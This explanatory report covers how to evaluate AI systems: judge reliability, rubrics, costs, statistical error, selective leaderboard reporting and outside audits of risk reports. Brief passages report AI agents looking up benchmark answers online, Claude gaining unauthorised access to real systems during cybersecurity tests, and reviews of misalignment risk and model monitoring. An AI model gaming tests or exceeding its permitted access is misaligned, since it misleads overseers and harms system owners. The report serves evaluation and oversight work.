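Lukassen and colleagues found that an emotional tone or an invented citation still swayed the newest judges. But the rewriting may also have made the emotional answers less clear, and a judge is right to distrust a fake citation. The shop can run a similar test on its own judge by adding an apology or a reference to the policy to replies that staff have already graded.

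### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that experts' labels can change, although all of these checks treat them as fixed. Nine people who build products on language models tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes graders for them and compares the results with the user's own grades. In the task provided, a model had to extract well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

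People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Two participants in their study began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when a tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike". One participant gave bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

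A judge is harder to validate when the human grader's criteria drift. If, halfway through the sample, a member of the shop's staff starts to fail replies that lack a payment date, no consistent judge can match the grades in both halves. The team should grade a first batch to settle the criteria, write them down, and then grade the whole sample again. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading said afterwards that everyone should have to look at 20 examples before starting.

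The study had few participants and a single main task, so it shows that drift happens but not how much it changes scores. Later work suggests that drift isn't always an improvement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded chatbot answers over several rounds became familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate. Some confused an answer's correctness with its depth or with how up to date it was.

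*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compares two waves of ratings of research ideas and uses control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards moved between them. Without this check, more lenient rating could be mistaken for better ideas. The shop can run a similar check by mixing a few old replies into each new batch.

### What a rubric settles and what it leaves out

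A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of requirements that an output either meets or doesn't. People find it easier to agree on whether a reply states the refund amount than on whether it is good. In *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, three human raters were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria. The model judge agreed with them 96.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. On GDPval, where experts rank whole pieces of work, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The tasks differ, so rubrics may not account for the whole gap.

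However, agreement on the criteria doesn't show that they are the right ones. A reply can state the amount, the date and the reason and still leave the customer confused. The shop's staff can look for missing criteria by accepting or rejecting each reply as a whole before they see the rubric. If they reject replies that meet every criterion, the rubric is incomplete.

A judge's verdict may also depend little on what the criterion says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria in 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the responses unchanged, so every verdict should have reversed too. Only 16.8% did with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts. A team can easily run the same test on its own judge. If the judge passes a reply for stating the refund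 amount, it should fail that reply when the rubric says to leave the amount out.

Anthropic suggests grading each quality with a separate judge. This should stop a friendly tone from influencing the verdict on accuracy. However, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list.

### How far experts agree with each other

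OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agree with each other. No grader can match every expert when the experts disagree, so a fair standard for a grader is how often one expert agrees with another.

Agreement between human graders, the standard for a model judge, varies widely between tasks. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people who graded computing exams agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.948. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in tax law fully agreed on only 3 of 20 statements, although the model judge's scores followed the average of the human scores fairly closely. A judge with a kappa of 0.6 would be a poor substitute for the exam graders but might be as good as another tax lawyer.

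A judge can agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other and still not be interchangeable with them. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the judge's score was within ten points of a human's in 40% of cases, compared with 46.7% for two humans, but the judge was also 6.4 points more lenient on average. Much of the error from random differences between experts averages out over a few hundred items, but adding items doesn't correct a judge's leniency. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider their own grader a full substitute for experts.

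The shop should therefore have two people label the same replies before it treats the judge's disagreement with one of them as an error. The blog post *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* recommends that team leaders go through a few human grades together, and predicts that they will disagree with the grader and with one another. Some disagreement is noise, like that among the software maintainers who rejected changes their projects had already merged, and some comes from unclear rules. If two staff members agree on only 75 of 100 replies and the judge agrees with each of them on 74, the team will probably gain more from clarifying the refund policy than from rewriting the judge's instructions.

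## What does this work cost, and how much of it can be shared?

The shop's staff can label 100 short replies in about a day. Tests of professional work take much longer to write and grade, and the people who can do it charge far more. Few organisations publish their full costs, so most of the evidence is hours worked, numbers of reviewers and computing costs.

### Writing and checking items

For OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. These experts wrote 1,320 tasks, and each task went through about five human reviews. A task takes a professional seven hours on average, so producing a finished example for each would take about 9,200 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person, before any reviewing.

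Smaller sets also need many people. Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialised data suppliers to make the 206 tasks in GDPx. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports that 256 experts contributed to its benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. To check the tasks, experts who had not seen them before did 96 from scratch, taking an average of 1.37 hours on each. The check took only about 130 hours of work in total and found a minor fault in 10% of the tasks.

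Finding faults later takes more labour. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI needed 5,097 reviews, three for each of 1,699 problems. Its 2026 audit of that benchmark had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems. That took at least 828 more reviews, or about ten for each of the 82 faulty problems it found. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro added another 1,430, with five engineers reviewing each of 286 flagged tasks. OpenAI has not published how long a review took. At half an hour each, the three rounds would total about 3,700 hours, nearly two years' work for one person.

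### Human baselines

A team that wants to compare a model with people has to pay people to do the same tasks. An undated advertisement, METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour plus two bonuses based on the average time a task takes. Everyone who completes the task gets $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest person gets a further $100 for each hour of it. If three engineers complete a task in an average of eight hours, they earn $2,400 in basic pay, $1,200 in completion bonuses and an $800 speed bonus, for a total of $4,400.

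Rates vary with the field and the test. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills relevant to biosecurity, paid specialists $200 per finished task, with a five-hour limit. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates that an expert can answer at most two of GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions an hour, so one person would need about 100 hours for all 198.

Many human attempts also produce nothing usable. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Some of the others failed, some broke the rules by using AI tools, and some were on tasks outside the study. By January 2026, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

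### Grading and computing

Expert grading on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours per model. Patwardhan and colleagues compared seven models, so the grading took about 14,000 hours if the graders judged every comparison separately.

Model judges are much cheaper, but they can still cost more than the run they grade. On PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 costs about $8,000, and grading its work with the small o3-mini model costs $1,320. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $16,600.

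The best public record of running costs is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by Princeton University researchers. The project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per trial, but evaluating one agent cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive. The choice of scaffold greatly affected the cost. On a test of using websites, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

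These figures are from 2025, and running a strong model on a hard test can now cost far more. One high-effort run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold cost about $41,000, as much as Kapoor and colleagues spent on all their trials.

### Why the cost recurs

Evaluation software needs maintenance because it depends on services that other companies change. Kapoor and colleagues found that preparing one benchmark could take a person a week. OpenAI then removed a setting from two of its models, which broke several scaffolds. Some providers replaced the model behind an existing name without telling anyone. Epoch AI points out that if agents can search the web, someone has to keep blocking more sites because new pages with the answers keep appearing.

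Tests also stop being hard enough. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated". In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do because it had too few hard tasks, so it had to rely partly on other evidence.

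New models make even a good test expensive to keep current. Kan and colleagues released GDPx on 1 November 2026, and by 26 November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had all released models that needed testing. A product team has fewer models to test, but it also has to rerun its evaluation whenever it changes its instructions or tools, and correct the test items whenever its policy changes.

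### A budget for 200 items

Suppose a team wants 200 items based on professional work and plans to run each one five times. It pays every expert and engineer $100 an hour, METR's basic rate. It allows a week for set-up, which is Kapoor and colleagues' estimate, and budgets $2 per trial, which is close to their average. The other quantities are guesses that a team should replace with its own.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
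|---|---|---|
| Writing items and reference solutions | 200 items, 2 hours each | $40,000 |
| Check by a second expert | 200 items, 30 minutes each | $10,000 |
| Setting up the software | 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Total to build the test | | $54,000 |
| Running the model | 1,000 trials at $2 | $2,000 |
| Model judge | 1,000 outputs at $0.10 | $100 |
| Expert grading | 10% of outputs, 15 minutes each | $2,500 |
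| Total for each run | | $4,600 |

If the team runs the test once a month, the runs cost $55,200 in the first year, slightly more than building the test. Replacing 40 outdated items at 2.5 hours each adds $10,000, which brings the total, including building the test, to $119,200. A human baseline would add $40,000 if one expert spent two hours on each item.

The total depends most on how much of the grading experts do. If they graded every output, grading would cost $25,000 per run, or $300,000 a year. If the team ran each item only once and experts still graded 10% of the outputs, a run would cost $920, but the team would not learn whether the model succeeds consistently.

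The shop's test would be much cheaper. If staff paid $25 an hour can write and check a refund case in 15 minutes, 200 cases cost $1,250. Frequent runs may then become the main expense. The newsletter *We need better evals for LLM applications* describes a developer who tries 20 ideas a day, each on 1,000 examples at one cent per example, which costs $200 a day. The developer can also wait tens of minutes to hours for each run.

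### Who can pay

The leading AI companies can afford all of this. Hugging Face calls evaluation a "rounding error" next to the $50 million to $100 million cost of training a leading model. These companies can also spread the cost of a large test such as GDPval over every model they release.

A company that uses models has less to do because it only needs to test its own product. Its staff already know what a good answer looks like, and it can draw test items from its records. It can also compare the cost of testing with the cost of mistakes. A budget of $119,200 a year makes sense for an assistant that handles millions of dollars in refunds, but not for one that drafts a few emails a day.

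Academics and small safety groups have the most trouble paying for evaluations, because they often want to test the most capable models on the hardest tasks and have no product revenue. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. Running Kapoor and colleagues' entire leaderboard eight times to measure consistency would cost about $320,000.

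These groups save money in ways that weaken their results:

- They run fewer trials. Epoch AI ran each model four times in its comparison of providers, instead of the usual 8 to 32, to save money.
- They leave out expensive models. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.
- They use a reduced test. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that doesn't run the agent's code, because many groups could not afford the full one. It costs less than half as much, but it can't show whether the code reproduces a paper's results.

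Some groups accept help from the industry they are testing. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues free use of its models. When Epoch AI compared providers, the intermediary OpenRouter paid for the runs on its service, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control. Such help allows work that would not otherwise happen, but a company can stop it at any time.

Another option is to wait for prices to fall. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, reports that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a $20,000 evaluation would cost about $2,200 after one year. But by then many people would be using the capability. Cottier therefore argues that someone has to pay for early evaluation, and estimates that doing it thoroughly would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

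More money would not solve everything. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked why METR did not add more long tasks. People who appear to be METR staff replied that the existing, incomplete baselines took several researcher-years, and that most tasks longer than about 16 hours are not fully self-contained. As tasks get longer, fewer people can do them.

### Using fewer items

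Teams can sometimes reduce computing costs without losing much information. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing for question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the reduction is only a factor of two to 3.5. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studied eight agent benchmarks. Evaluating one agent on seven of them costs a median of about $800. The paper's method keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, because tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail don't help to rank them. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead predicts from the first steps of a trial whether the agent will succeed, so that the evaluator can stop early.

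Neither method helps much with a new custom evaluation. The team has no results from earlier agents to base a selection on, and in the budget above, running the model costs less than grading a tenth of its outputs. A shorter test that preserves a ranking may also give a poor estimate of how often a model fails, especially if it leaves out the easy tasks.

### What teams can share

Software is the easiest part to share. With Kapoor and colleagues' harness, preparing a benchmark takes hours instead of up to a week, and running one on hundreds of machines at once takes hours instead of weeks. METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023 but has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Before relying on Inspect, METR compared five models on both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, so a team that changes its software should rerun some old models.

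Whole tests can be shared too. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of Inspect Evals, a public collection that then held more than 70 tests. Volunteers do much of the work, with groups of five to ten engineers spending five weeks rewriting published benchmarks to run on Inspect. They try to get within 5% of the published score, but often miss because the original paper left out settings such as the temperature.

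Cost limits this check as well. When a full run is too expensive, volunteers test a random sample, spending up to $100 or covering 10% to 20% of the items. If a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model passes half of them, its score on a sample of 100 has a standard error of about five points. A correct copy could miss the published score by more than five points by chance. Abbas and colleagues also warn that an error in a shared test spreads to everyone who uses it.

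A team can rarely borrow the content of its tests. The shop can use Inspect to run its assistant, and someone else's code to compare a refund with the stored amount, but only the shop can decide whether a dented toaster counts as faulty. In the budget above, ready-made software would save most of the $4,000 for set-up but none of the $50,000 for writing and checking items. Sharing software saves more when the test environment is complicated, such as one with hundreds of separate software projects.

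### Sharing results and keeping tests private

Sharing results could also save money. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run the same model on the same test, and who each publish a single number that nobody else can build on. It promotes Every Eval Ever, a common format for results, with tools that convert logs from Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into that format. Abbas and colleagues also want a trusted database of past runs. But some of this duplication is useful. Epoch AI had to pay to run GPQA again on one Claude model to show that the published score was hard to reproduce.

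Tests themselves are harder to share, because publishing them lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. After its first audit, OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks, an approach it described as "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". A private test protects against memorised answers, so a team may be able to use it for longer. It will still get easier as models improve, though, and the few private benchmarks in the study of saturation did not clearly last longer than public ones. Outsiders also can't check a private test for faults, and several organisations may each pay to write nearly the same one.

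OpenAI compromised with GDPval by publishing 220 of its tasks and keeping the other 1,100 private, so others can see what the test is like without having all of it. OpenAI also advises anyone who publishes a test to protect the files with a password and include a marker that lets developers filter them out of training data. Both measures rely on developers' cooperation. Abbas and colleagues propose a trusted central system through which researchers could run private tests without seeing or leaking them, but no standard system existed when they wrote.

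### Tests that AI systems audit or write

AI already makes tests cheaper to check. When OpenAI's agents identified a type of fault in SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The agents reduced the need for human reviewers but did not replace them, because the engineers still found more faults.

Kapoor and colleagues used a model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, and checked by hand a sample of what it flagged. They found that some agents had looked up the answers online. On a fourth benchmark, they used the same method and found that a scaffold's worked examples included test items. They had to discard those runs, which they had already paid for.

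Models are worse at deciding what to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results on skills that matter for AI research. One task was to design a new evaluation. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

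Running an evaluation also takes judgement. Hong and colleagues report that in one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the other models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then mistook its own error for a finding. An experienced evaluator would have suspected the limit first.

METR's designers needed original research ideas, whereas the shop mostly needs variations on cases it already understands. Models can draft these variations, as they do when they write questions from a company's documents. If drafts halved the time experts spend writing the 200 items in the budget, the team would save $20,000, five times the cost of setting up the software. It would still have to pay for the second expert's check, which might take longer if the drafts contained mistakes a human writer would not make.

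## How far can results from a team's own evaluation be trusted?

The 200-item test in the budget above costs $119,200 in its first year, and it still may not distinguish between two good models. Chance alone can move a score by several points. The team's own choices and mistakes can move it further, and outsiders often can't see enough of the work to know whether that happened.

### Chance

Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed checked whether chance could explain their results, although the basic method is simple. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, borrows it from the analysis of experiments in other sciences. Miller treats a test's items as a random draw from a much larger set of possible items. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* items, the standard error of its score is

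SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

For a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 71% to 83%.

Teams usually care more about the difference between two models' scores than about either score alone. If both models score near 70% on 100 items, each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(4.6² + 4.6²), or about 6.5 points, so a lead must reach about 13 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

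When both models take the same items, the errors are not independent, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models item by item. If *r* is the correlation between their item scores, then

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error drops to 4.6 points and a lead of about nine points is enough. The two models would then get different results on roughly 21 of the 100 items, and a nine-point lead would mean that one model got 15 of these right and the other got 6. An exact calculation is slightly stricter with so few items, so a nine-point lead is borderline. The team can gain this precision without further testing if it has kept the result for each item.

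Miller illustrates the method with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon's lead (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in many languages) | 2,500 | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Galleon's lead on MATH is too large for chance to explain. Dreadnought wins the other two by wider margins, so a buyer might well choose it, but chance could explain both of those wins.

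MGSM's interval is wide for a test with 2,500 questions because it really has only 250, each translated into several languages. A model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Statisticians call such groups of related items clusters, and Miller adjusts the standard error for them:

SE (clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)]

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different items from the same cluster, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. When Miller applied the formula to real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.9 points to 1.6. The standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

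The same thing happens when a model drafts variations on a team's real cases. Suppose the shop turns 40 complaints into 200 items by rewording each one in five ways. If the assistant always passes or fails all five versions together, the test has only 40 independent items. A score of 80% then has a standard error of 6.3 points, while the simple formula gives 2.8.

The simple formula also fails for perfect scores. If an assistant passes all 20 items in a regression set, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But an assistant that fails 14% of such requests would still pass 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

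### More trials or more items

Repeated trials reduce chance error only up to a point. Part of the error comes from which items happen to be in the test, and part from the model's luck on each attempt. With *K* trials per item,

SE = √[(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*]

where *V* is the variance of the model's true success rates across items and *W* is the average variance between trials of one item. More trials shrink only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes *V* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. On 100 items, the standard error is then 5.0 points with one trial, 4.1 with two and 3.5 with four. However many trials the team runs, it won't go below 2.9.

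Counting every trial as a separate item is a mistake. In the same example, a team with 200 items and five trials of each might treat these as 1,000 independent results and calculate a standard error of 1.6 points, when the correct figure is 2.4.

Some evaluators lower the temperature to make the model's answers more consistent. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that lower temperature. Suppose the questions are true-or-false. At temperature 0, a question that the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question at 40% becomes one it always gets wrong. In the example above, this triples *V*, which more trials cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If success rates are spread evenly between one-third and 100%, the average rises from 67% to 75%, although the model is the same.

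A team can calculate how many items it needs before it writes any. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *δ*²

where *D* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on an item. Miller sets *D* at 1/9, a made-up but reasonable value that leaves out variation between trials. Detecting a three-point difference then takes about 969 independent questions.

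Few custom evaluations are that large. Under Miller's assumptions, the 200-item test with five trials per item can reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more. Detecting differences half that size takes four times as many items. At $250 to write and check each one, the extra 600 would cost $150,000. A small test is still useful when the effects are large, as they often are early in a product's development. If new instructions raise the shop's pass rate from 60% to 85%, 100 items are enough to detect the improvement.

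### The best of several attempts

Suppose a team tries ten sets of instructions on 100 items, and each has a true pass rate of 50%. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of five points, and the best of the ten will be about 57.7% on average. The team may honestly believe it has found better instructions. The expected gain from luck grows with the number of attempts:

| Set-ups tried | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain with 100 items and a 50% pass rate |
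|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 points |

These figures assume that the errors in the scores are independent, but the errors are usually correlated because the set-ups share the same items and often most of the same instructions. If the errors of every pair of set-ups have a correlation of *r*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 7.7 points to 5.4, and one of 0.8 reduces them to 3.4. Some set-ups may also be better than others, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. The team can find out how much by running the winner on new items, where its earlier luck no longer counts.

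This kind of luck can make a research method look effective when it isn't. Researchers often try many versions of their own method and compare the best one with a single run of the old method. If they tried ten versions of the new method, they should give the old one ten attempts too, or test both on new items.

A team can also bias its score without noticing by rereading only the answers its grader failed. Suppose the grader wrongly fails five of 100 answers and wrongly passes five others, so that the score of 70% happens to be right. A team that rereads only the failures will find the first five mistakes and raise the score to 75%. Each correction is justified, but the score is now five points too high. The team should reread some of the passes as well.

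### Selective reporting on a public leaderboard

Developers have used the same kind of selection on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous models' answers to a prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates players' strength from who beats whom. The method assumes that each score comes from an unbiased sample of contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests involving 243 models and found that some developers could test several versions in private and publish only the best score.

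"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted ten private model versions from Google and 27 from Meta on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. The paper found none from academic laboratories and suggests that only some developers may have known they could test models privately.

To see how much scores could differ by chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the leaderboard's operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If those margins are 95% confidence intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points above the model's true level, if the errors were independent.

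That is a rough lower limit, because real versions also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models scoring between them. Their simulation is a poor guide to the typical gain, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

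A developer that privately compares 27 versions and releases the one people like best may be giving its customers a better model, and part of the higher score is then deserved. But luck still inflates the winning score, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. They accept that private tests have legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before launch, but propose that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, say, three private versions at a time.

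Labs with access to the leaderboard's data could tune their models more directly. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, by the paper's estimate, while 83 open-weight models together received under 30%. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

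Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought one of the company's models was appearing too rarely. They disclose this. They also say that the operators published a policy in December 2024 promising to sample models consistently, but report that large differences continued afterwards. Their data ends in April 2025, so the study can't show how the leaderboard works now.

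A team that tests its own product is as free as these developers to choose which results to report, and usually no outsider can count its private attempts.

### Faults that look like findings

Chance and selection distort a measurement that otherwise works, but a faulty set-up can produce a result that has nothing to do with the models' ability. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Hong and colleagues, for example, an output limit set too low left 22% of the runs without an answer.

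Such an error can easily be mistaken for a real result. If the harness counts the unfinished runs as wrong, a model that would otherwise score 80% gets about 62%. Over 1,000 independent runs, that score would have a standard error of only 1.5 points, so repeating the experiment would produce much the same number.

A tight output limit can also reverse a ranking, because some models reason at greater length than others. Suppose one model gets 80% right without a limit and a terser model gets 70%. If the limit cuts off 30% of the first model's runs but only 5% of the second's, the first scores 56% and the second 66.5%.

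To catch this, the harness should record why each run ended and report unfinished runs separately from wrong answers. The team can then double the limit on a sample of items. If the score rises sharply, the limit was part of what the test measured. The lower score is still the relevant one if the shop's assistant has to answer within the same limit in live use.

Some errors are easy to spot, as when Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on a test where guessing would score 25%. An erroneous score of 62% would be easier to miss, particularly if the team expected the model to struggle. Teams are also more likely to investigate a fault that makes their own method look bad than one that makes it look good. Favourable results therefore need the same checks as disappointing ones, including reading the transcripts.

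### What outsiders cannot check

Readers can look for these problems only if they can see the evidence. Anthropic has public and private versions of its risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers, who work for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August.

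The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have found no flaw in its reasoning and still overestimated the monitoring.

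Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

The two versions of the August report also described AI's effect on Anthropic's research differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with 1.97 but would have left most readers with a different impression.

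METR had much more access for its next study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

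The benchmark evidence in that study shows how much analysts' choices can matter. METR's main estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. The choice of method therefore added at least as much uncertainty as the models' scores did.

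METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since faster progress at other companies could add to the risks METR studies. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but without it outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

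Readers have to rely on METR's independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Private access changed METR's view on at least one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

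### What it costs to let others check

Readers need to know the model version, provider, instructions, temperature, output limit, scaffold, harness version and grader, which a team can write down in an afternoon. They also need to know how many set-ups the team tried, because they cannot work that out themselves. The instructions may be a trade secret, but disclosing most of the other settings reveals little.

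A team can also publish its results for individual items without publishing the items themselves. The shop could release a numbered list of passes and failures that shows which items belong to the same cluster but contains no customer's words. Other people could then calculate the standard error and compare models item by item, though they could not check whether the grader was right. Miller suggests that reports on two or more models include at least the differences and correlations between them, and the standard errors of the differences.

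Reading transcripts takes much more work than reading a description of the test, but it can reveal faults that the description leaves out. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anyone who had read only the intended set-up would have believed that the tests were isolated from the internet.

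Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find those incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organization. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

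The shop's transcripts are far fewer, but they contain names, addresses and orders. If staff need five minutes to remove these details from each transcript, 1,000 transcripts would take about 83 hours. Publishing the transcripts would also reveal the test items. The shop could show a sample to one trusted reviewer instead.

Fixing the analysis plan in advance takes almost no work and limits a team's freedom to pick favourable results. Before the run, the team writes down its main comparison, the number of trials, the rule for leaving out faulty items and the result that would change its mind. It can keep the plan secret and still prove its date by publishing a hash, a short code that anyone can later recompute from the file to check that it hasn't been altered. The team can still run other analyses, but it should label the findings as exploratory and test them again on new items. A plan can't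 fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and writing one for every small product change would be excessive. Plans make more sense for release decisions and published claims.

New items are the best protection against tuning, but a small set detects only large problems. The shop could easily miss a true drop of ten points with its 20 reserved items, because a 70% score on that many items has a standard error of about ten points. At the rates in the earlier budget, 50 new professional items cost $12,500.

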